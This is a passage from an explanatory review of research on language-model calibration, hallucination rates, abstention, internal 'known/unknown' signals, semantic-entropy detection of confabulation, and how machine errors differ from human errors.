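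They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have written it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had produced it, or in the user's turn, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models rated the answer as more likely to be right when it was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

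Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias", but in the main experiment the models hadn't chosen the answers. The researchers presented each question's four options one at a time as the model's or the user's answer, so three of the four were wrong, and the model might never have picked them. Since only one option can be right, the four probabilities should add up to 100%. For answers in the assistant's turn they added up to roughly 200% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, and for answers in the user's turn to roughly 135% to 243%. The proposed remedy, showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it, improves calibration and needs no retraining, but the totals suggest that a good deal of overconfidence would remain.

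The bias may help explain an odd result in the study by Michael and colleagues. One of their six sets consisted of ready-made answers that the prompt presented as the model's own earlier work. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were right. With the same prompt, o3 gave them an average confidence of 54%, so the wording doesn't have this effect on every model.

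### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

A model might be overconfident because it has no internal information that distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones, or because it has that information but the confidence number it states doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found evidence for the second explanation in three small open models.

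A model processes a question by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second weighted sum predicted the confidence the model would state. The two sets of weights were practically unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation. This suggests that the model's stated confidence doesn't draw on the same information as the first prediction.

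The pair then altered the activations for each question to move stated confidence towards the first prediction. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 35 points to 3 in Mistral-7B, from 15 to 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 36 to 11 in Qwen2.5-7B. The method requires access to a model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, and nobody knows yet whether the result holds for much larger models.

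Their claim about "reasoning contamination" is less convincing. They report that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply makes the two signals conflict. But their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the written reasoning comes too late to affect the rating. In the study by Michael and colleagues, most prompts asked for the reasoning first, and the models built for reasoning were better calibrated than the others.

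### One answer, several scores

Studies differ on whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts accuracy. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, trace part of the disagreement to how researchers read the token probability.

Researchers collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions, along with the confidence the models had stated. They kept the answers and stated confidence fixed and recomputed the probability of each answer's text after different prompts. The typical probability per token averaged 0.15 when the prompt was just the question, and 0.73 when it was the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

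The prompt also affected how token probability ranked the answers. Its AUROC was 0.57 with the plain question and 0.76 with the original prompt, while the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 in both cases because the stated confidences were the same. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence is the better measure if they used the plain question, but the worse one if they used the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better measure switched by more than chance could explain.

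Stated confidence could also depend more on how a correct answer was worded than on whether an answer was correct. When Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers to rate, a correct answer got only about 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. On a trivia set that lists several accepted forms of each answer, using the standard form instead of an alternative changed confidence by 11 points.

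They also found a mild version of the ownership bias when models weren't told who had written each answer. When a model got a question wrong, it rated its own wrong answer about 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer. Some of the bias may therefore come from models giving higher ratings to answers they tend to produce anyway, whoever seems to have written them.

Developers who want a system to abstain when its token probability falls below a cut-off need to set that cut-off under the prompt the finished system will use, because a cut-off chosen under one prompt can be badly wrong under another. The study mostly covers short answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the same shift appeared in models with up to 72 billion.

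### Error rate and hallucination rate

Calibration studies usually require systems to answer every question. In ordinary use, systems can also decline to answer, and one that declines when it would otherwise be wrong can be safe to use even if it never states its confidence as a percentage. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for the testing company Artificial Analysis around the choice between answering and declining.

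The benchmark asks for short facts in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The model can't search the web, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. Another language model does the marking. Three figures summarise the results:

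- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which includes partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

The error rate, meaning the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, is therefore the accuracy minus the net score.

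Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026. It has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered 12% of the questions wrongly. On the remaining 9% it abstained or gave a partial answer. It missed 21% of the questions in all, which makes its hallucination rate 12/21, or about 57%. (Rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

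Of Fable 5.2's 91 clearly right or wrong answers, 12 (about 13%) were wrong. The 57% figure is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it failed to get right. On those questions, it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained or gave a partial answer, even though the prompt told it to abstain when unsure.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.2. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the third of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't have scored more than that. Given its 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy is at most about 66% and its error rate is between 1% and 4%. Per hundred questions, it would give a user at least a dozen fewer right answers than Fable 5.2 and roughly 8 to 11 fewer wrong ones. Which of the two is more reliable depends on how much worse a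 wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store many specialist facts, so it presumably gets its low rate by abstaining on most of the benchmark.

Results from the original benchmark in November 2025 show how much the two rates can differ. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

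| Model | Benchmark version | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it abstained on most of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It still gave more wrong answers than right ones because it answered so few questions correctly.

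Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at the benchmark's original launch, 4.8. Its error rate was 31%, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 had a higher hallucination rate. The later version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement in error rate is probably larger. A system can therefore give users far fewer wrong answers without getting any better at abstaining when it doesn't know.

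The error rate is no better as a single measure, because it depends on how hard the questions are, and a system that never answers has an error rate of zero. The net score partly fixes this, but a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models at the original launch. The net score also treats one wrong answer as cancelling out one right answer. If each wrong answer subtracted ten points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would drop from 67 to −41.

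Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the company's overall index of model ability, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. This gives developers a reason to train models to abstain. Nine of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey by Kalai and colleagues gave them no such reason.

### Longer answers, with sources to check

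Short factual questions are a narrow test, and web search makes many of them easy. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95% of SimpleQA right, and that about 3% of that benchmark's questions are faulty. Their own benchmark is closer to how people use chatbots for work. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

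A third model, the judge, then picks out individual claims, searches for each cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one response cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the benchmark's answers should not change over time, so the claim failed. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge instead looks for packages, functions and settings that don't exist, and fails the whole response if it finds one.

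The table gives the percentage that failed for the two models that the group tested both with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

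GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were leading models in early 2026, and both have stronger successors. Search helped greatly with research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on programming.

On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7%. But the cited source still didn't support 30% of its claims, and for GPT-5.2 the figure was 52%. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedias. A working link to a real paper is therefore weak evidence that the sentence next to it is true, and the user has to read the paper to check.

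These percentages aren't ordinary error rates, because a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and the group deliberately chose obscure topics. Half of the research questions, for instance, came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was sound and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The humans agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions. The judge is accurate enough to trust a drop from 84% to 30%, but not a difference of two or three points.

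In the fields that required citations, claims failed more often in later turns of the conversations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, as one would expect from a model that conditions on all the earlier text, including its own mistakes. In programming, claims failed less often in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

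More reasoning did not always help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 26% at the highest setting, though not steadily in between. Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning also tends to produce longer answers with more citations, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the group asked models about obscure but real papers and artworks and about ones it had made up. The models declined to answer more often on the invented items and struggled more with the real ones. The researchers' explanation is that the training text contains no consistent information about an invented title, but just enough about an obscure real one for a guess to have some chance of being right.

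## Whether a system can tell that it does not know

Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no representation of the limits of its knowledge is one version of a common argument about chatbots:

1. Nobody labels the statements in a model's training text as true or false.
2. Therefore nothing inside the model keeps track of what is true.
3. Therefore the model cannot detect that it is giving a wrong answer.

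The claim about labels is mostly right, but it doesn't imply the claim about the inside of the model, and experiments contradict much of that second claim.

### What a model can learn without labels

The claim about labels holds for pretraining. It is less true of a finished chatbot, because post-training rewards correct answers to checkable problems, and some developers also train their models to decline questions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) quotes Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, which mentions adding data to reduce hallucination by encouraging refusals. Still, no developer can label more than a small fraction of the facts that people ask about.

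Even a base model could track truth internally, although nobody labels its training text as true or false. Nobody labels the words as nouns and verbs either, yet models write grammatical sentences. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that people don't program these models directly. The models learn their own strategies during training, and their developers don't understand most of them. Training can produce a strategy that improves prediction even if nobody asked for it.

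A model predicts text better if it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Suppose a text is about to give the birthday of someone the model has no information about. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the penalty is ln 365, or 5.9. If it puts 90% on one arbitrary date and divides the rest evenly among the others, that date will nearly always be wrong, and the average penalty is 8.2. For Einstein's birthday, which appears often in the training text, putting 90% on the right date gives a penalty of only 0.1, while an even spread still gives 5.9. The model can get the lower penalty in both cases only if its activations differ for the two people.

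But the penalty trains the model to track how strongly the training text favors a particular next word, which is not quite the same as truth. If the text repeated a false birthday a thousand times, the model would minimize its penalty by giving the false date a high probability. So one should expect a model to track whether it has information, but truth only to the extent that the information is accurate.

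The best-known early evidence is a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In one test, P(True), a model generates several answers to a question, then sees them alongside one proposed answer and judges whether the proposed answer is "True" or "False". The probability it assigns to "True" is the confidence score. In the other, P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model further to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. According to Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, the self-evaluations correlated moderately with accuracy. A model could achieve this correlation by learning which kinds of question tend to be hard, so the result left open whether anything inside the model marks the particular things it has no information about.

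### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando's group looked inside the Gemma 2 models for a marker of whether a model has information about a given name. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models about each one. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, to look for features that were active only for known names or only for unknown ones.

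Researchers found features for both known and unknown names, mostly in the middle layers of the model. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features work across all four types of name, so they are unlikely to track something particular to basketball or pop music. The "unknown" feature was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

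To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the group changed them by hand while the chat version of the smallest model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer once the "known" feature was turned up. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

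The group found the features in the base model, before it had been trained to refuse. The signal therefore arose from predicting text, and post-training seems to have connected it to the words "I don't have access to that information". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model trained without truth labels has no internal signal that tracks the limits of its knowledge.

A model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer the question, so the group also searched for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same feature is active on sentences in ordinary web text, such as one reporting that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

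### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definitive record of such a person. When the researchers gave it the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates, so the model refuses by default. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress that default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball", but it declines to answer for Michael Batkin because his name doesn't activate the "known answer" features. When the researchers turned up those features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random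 sport, in some cases chess.

This arrangement can fail when the model has information about a person but not about that person's papers, because the name alone can switch off the refusal. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name any paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, which switch off the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy as well.

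It may also help explain why models tested by Fan's group declined more often on invented papers and artworks than on obscure real ones. A half-familiar title might suppress the default of declining to answer, while a made-up one would not.

The researchers acknowledge that the tracing method captures only part of what happens. They had to turn features up far beyond normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model refuse to answer the Michael Jordan question.

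### Does internal confidence decide whether a model answers?

A signal in the activations is useful only if it changes the output. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. In one question, the options for who received an engineering award in 2010 are three people and "Golden Gate".

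GPT-4o first answered every question, and the researchers recorded the probability of its chosen option. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The probability from the first round predicted the abstentions in the second about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, its topic or the availability of relevant documents. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, and each further 10 points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. The same held in broad terms for Gemma 3 27B and for models from DeepSeek and Qwen. (A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the group left it out of the analysis.)

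The researchers then changed Gemma 3's confidence to see whether abstention followed. They took the model's average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted its average on 25 low-confidence ones. While the model worked through 500 new questions, they added this difference to its activations to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it, compared with 28.2% when they changed nothing.

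The effect is large, but the design makes it somewhat less surprising. The researchers sorted questions into high and low confidence by the gap between the model's best answer and the abstention option. The pattern they added therefore partly represents "abstain less", and one would expect it to reduce abstention. The prediction from the first round to the second is cleaner evidence, because the researchers measured confidence before they introduced the abstention option.

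It is also worth looking at what GPT-4o gained by abstaining:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention option | 63.7% | 36.3% | – | 63.7% |
| With abstention option | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

The model abstained on more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only five points above the 63.7% expected from abstaining at random. This may be partly because the prompt falsely warned that some questions had no correct option. But Kumaran's group report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities after rescaling, so a simple program that withheld the least probable answers should have done much better than the model. Internal confidence only loosely influences whether the model abstains.

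Gemma 3's activations just before the answer predicted its confidence quite well but its correctness poorly (AUROC 0.59). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on confidence, not on any privileged access to whether the answer is correct.

Models also differ widely in how they behave when they lack the answer. With search and reasoning modes turned off, Şenol's group asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document they were given. The group combined three measures into a score from 0 to 1: how often the model declined to answer or hedged, how often it avoided flat false statements, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer (its calibration). Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models were very good at finding details that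 the document did contain. Models that declined or hedged more often were not reliably better calibrated.

A model that refused every question would get full marks for restraint on this test, because the group chose only questions beyond the models' knowledge. GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results are better evidence that a model can pick out the questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Asking ten times and grouping the answers

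Reading activations requires access to the inside of a model, which most people who use one don't have. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method that can work from the answers alone. It relies on the fact that a model without the information tends to give different answers each time, like DeepSeek-V3 with its three birthdays. The method has three steps:

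1. Put the same question to the model several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "3 July" and "He was born on July 3rd" count as one answer. Another language model makes these judgements.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

If a share p of the answers falls into a group, that group contributes −p ln p, and the entropy is the sum over all groups. Suppose ten answers to a question about a birthday split 4, 3, 2 and 1:

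| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1 January | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 9 March | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.28 |

The semantic entropy is 1.28 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 3.6 equally likely answers. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each gives a different date. A system can abstain, warn the user or run a search when the entropy exceeds a cut-off.

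This measure differs from older ones in grouping answers by meaning. If the model gave the right date ten times in ten different wordings, an entropy computed over exact wordings would be 2.30, which would wrongly indicate that the model was guessing wildly.

The table uses the simpler version of the method, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by its token probability, and the two perform about equally well. Farquhar's group tested six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69 and P(True) scored 0.70. A classifier trained on the models' activations also scored 0.69, and it did worse on questions from a different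 set than those it was trained on.

To test longer texts, the group had software split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4 again. Here too, semantic entropy worked better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can go wrong. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others, the software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the groups can also depend on the order of the answers. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. Suppose it judges that answer B matches both A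 and C, but A doesn't match C. If B comes first, all three end up in one group and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, C gets its own group and the entropy is 0.64.

Li and Du's alternative gives each pair of answers a similarity score and lets an answer belong partly to several groups. They report steadier results, especially with few samples. Like every other method of this type, their measure still depends on disagreement between answers.

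### Mistakes that come out the same every time

Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is for confabulations, which are arbitrary, and that it doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes systematic reasoning errors. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) adds that high entropy doesn't identify the cause, since the model may lack the fact or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it.

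Resampling can't catch an error that a model makes consistently, so its usefulness depends on how common such errors are. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They counted these errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, on trivia and school science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. So as models improve, resampling may miss a larger share of the errors that remain. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's much stronger systems.

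The group then tested several ways of detecting errors. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.83 |

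The result for semantic entropy is close to true by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the other rows are more informative. The model was also much worse at spotting the consistent errors when it reviewed its own answer, in P(True). The classifier still got some information from the activations, even though the researchers had trained it on trivia and tested it on science. A second model helped because different models tend to make different consistent mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

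*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why some mistakes go undetected from inside the model. Barack Obama's name appears near "Chicago" very often in training text. The model retrieves "Chicago" in the same way whether the question is where he studied, for which the paper treats it as the right answer, or where he was born, which was Honolulu. For an obscure person such as "Brenda Johnston", the model has nothing to retrieve, and it produces an answer like "Portland" through a different process that is easier to detect.

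The group separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the name to the answer and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as strongly associated with the name if its probabilities changed more than those of the average right answer. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were right, 7,381 were wrong but not strongly associated with the name, and 1,406 were wrong and strongly associated with it.

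Detectors worked well on the unassociated errors, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on the associated ones. Similarly, a model trained to refuse learned to refuse 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

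The criterion for sorting the errors guarantees some resemblance between associated errors and right answers. But the group found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation. The resemblance is also consistent with the Karpathy example, where a famous name led to a famous paper in the right field, and with what the pretraining penalty encourages.

Associated errors made up 16% of this model's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. People often ask about popular subjects, so they probably encounter more of these errors than a test full of obscure names would suggest.

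### What a model reports about itself

Asking a chatbot whether it knows something may not reveal whether it does. When Ferrando's group asked a model "Are you sure you know" followed by a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no information about. Adjusting the model's "known" and "unknown" features changed the answer a little, so the model had a usable signal that its reply mostly didn't reflect. Models' stated confidence has a similar weakness. Miao and Ungar found it almost unrelated to the internal pattern that predicts accuracy.

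It is hard to check a model's report about itself, because usually nobody knows the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept to a model while it works, then ask the model about its internal state. Since the researchers chose the concept, they can check the report against it. The paper warns that models may make up statements about their own mental states, but finds that they sometimes report correctly, and describes this as a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness". It leaves open how far the finding applies to ordinary use, where nobody has injected a concept.

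Later experiments suggest that a model's internal information is often more accurate than what it reports. When asked whether anyone had injected a concept, the model in *Latent Introspection* (2026) was most likely to answer "no", whether or not someone had. Yet its intermediate layers carried a detectable trace of the injection, and better prompts raised its accuracy to as much as 84%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect something unusual but often made up which concept it was. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who used a small amount of extra training to raise detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. Even then, the models named the right concept at most 71.2% of the time.

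These figures show that a fluent explanation can accompany a real signal and still describe it incorrectly. If a chatbot apologises and says it "confused two sources", the user has little reason to believe that explanation. The figures don't measure how well a chatbot can report its ignorance, because detecting an injected concept is a different task from recognising that it doesn't know someone's birthday.

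Asking a model to check its answer has some value, but less than the wording of its reply suggests. In experiments by Kumaran's group, a model rated its own earlier answer in a separate step. The rating distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's token probabilities did, but it helped predict when the model would abstain, even after accounting for those probabilities.

### How much of the argument survives

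Automated answering systems sometimes have a usable sign that they are failing but don't act on it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai when asked three times, which showed that it was guessing, and a few lines of software could have repeated the question automatically. The PGGB answers look like the same kind of guess, although nobody has published the internal measurements that would confirm it. Developers can change the design of these systems so that they act on such signs.

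The claim is much closer to the truth for mistakes like placing Obama's birth in Chicago. The model repeats the answer, gives it a high probability, and retrieves it in much the same way as a correct fact. Tan's results suggest that the activations may hold a weak trace of the error, but nobody can read it reliably, especially on unfamiliar subjects. If the training text is uniformly wrong about something, there may be no trace at all.

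This limits a popular remedy, which is to save time and money by having a system search the web only when its internal confidence is low. That would work for an unknown birthday, but if the familiar name also kept confidence high on the Karpathy question, the search would never start. Catching such a mistake requires a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as searching on every factual question or comparing the answer with a different model's.

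## How machine errors differ from human errors

People rely on outside checks to catch each other's mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people start to slip when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb the surgeon should operate on and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that checks like these developed over a very long time to fit the mistakes people commonly make. They argue that language models make different kinds of mistakes, so the old checks won't be enough.

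They claim that machine errors differ from human errors in three ways. First, human mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, while a model's mistakes are spread fairly evenly across topics. Second, people who are bad at calculus tend to admit it, but a model's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. Third, a model's mistakes are weird, in that it is about as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong.

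Each of these differences would undermine a different way of saving effort on checking. A manager who has learned where a new employee is weak can check only that part of the work, as long as the employee's mistakes cluster there. If the employee asks for help when a task is too hard, the manager can check even less. A checklist also saves effort, but it covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Schneier and Sanders say a business that uses a model has to be sure the model won't forget what money is, a mistake that no auditor's checklist covers.

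### Where the errors fall

Machine errors cluster on certain kinds of questions. GPT-4o did far better on reading questions than on logic puzzles, and models rarely get a capital city wrong but often get a birthday wrong. These clusters depend on things like how often a fact appears in the training text or how a word breaks into tokens. Users can't see these things, so a model's errors are much harder to predict than a calculus student's.

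*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, is the best early study of how machine errors differ from human errors. The researchers gave several families of models, including the GPT models of the time, tasks such as additions, anagrams and geography questions, and compared the results with how hard people found each item. Items that were easy for people were generally easy for the models too, so the errors weren't random. But the researchers found no level of difficulty at which the models were free of errors, so users had to check even the easy answers. Bigger and more heavily post-trained models did better but still got some easy items wrong. Those models are now old, and their successors rarely fail at simple addition. The lasting finding is that a model's errors can follow human difficulty on average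 without disappearing from easy tasks.

A test of everyday questions found that chatbot errors fell into clusters that a person could have predicted. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. The two main kinds of recurring error were giving out-of-date rules or figures as current and presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

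A person who learned the rules in London some years ago would make the same mistakes. The title refers to another problem, that a chatbot can give a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. But Full Fact reports clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one where the model stopped making sense altogether. The title therefore makes the problem sound more common than Full Fact found it to be. Even a few such cases are a problem for anyone who approves a system after one good test.

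### Easy questions, over and over

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a benchmark that measures this kind of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in a row.

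The top five models got between 96% and 98% of individual answers right, and at least one answer right in every family of questions. On average, they got every answer right in 85.8% of families. The technical report's abstract doesn't name the models behind these scores, but *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) does. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of individual answers right and had the highest share of families with every answer right, at 92.4%. On that second measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

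Some of the drop in the chance of getting every answer in a series right is simple arithmetic. If a system is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 98% chance (0.99²) of getting two answers in a row right and about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting ten in a row right.

| Right on each attempt | All 10 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
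| 97.8% | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| 90.8% | 38.1% | 21.3% |

The same sums apply to a job with ten steps in which any wrong step spoils the result.

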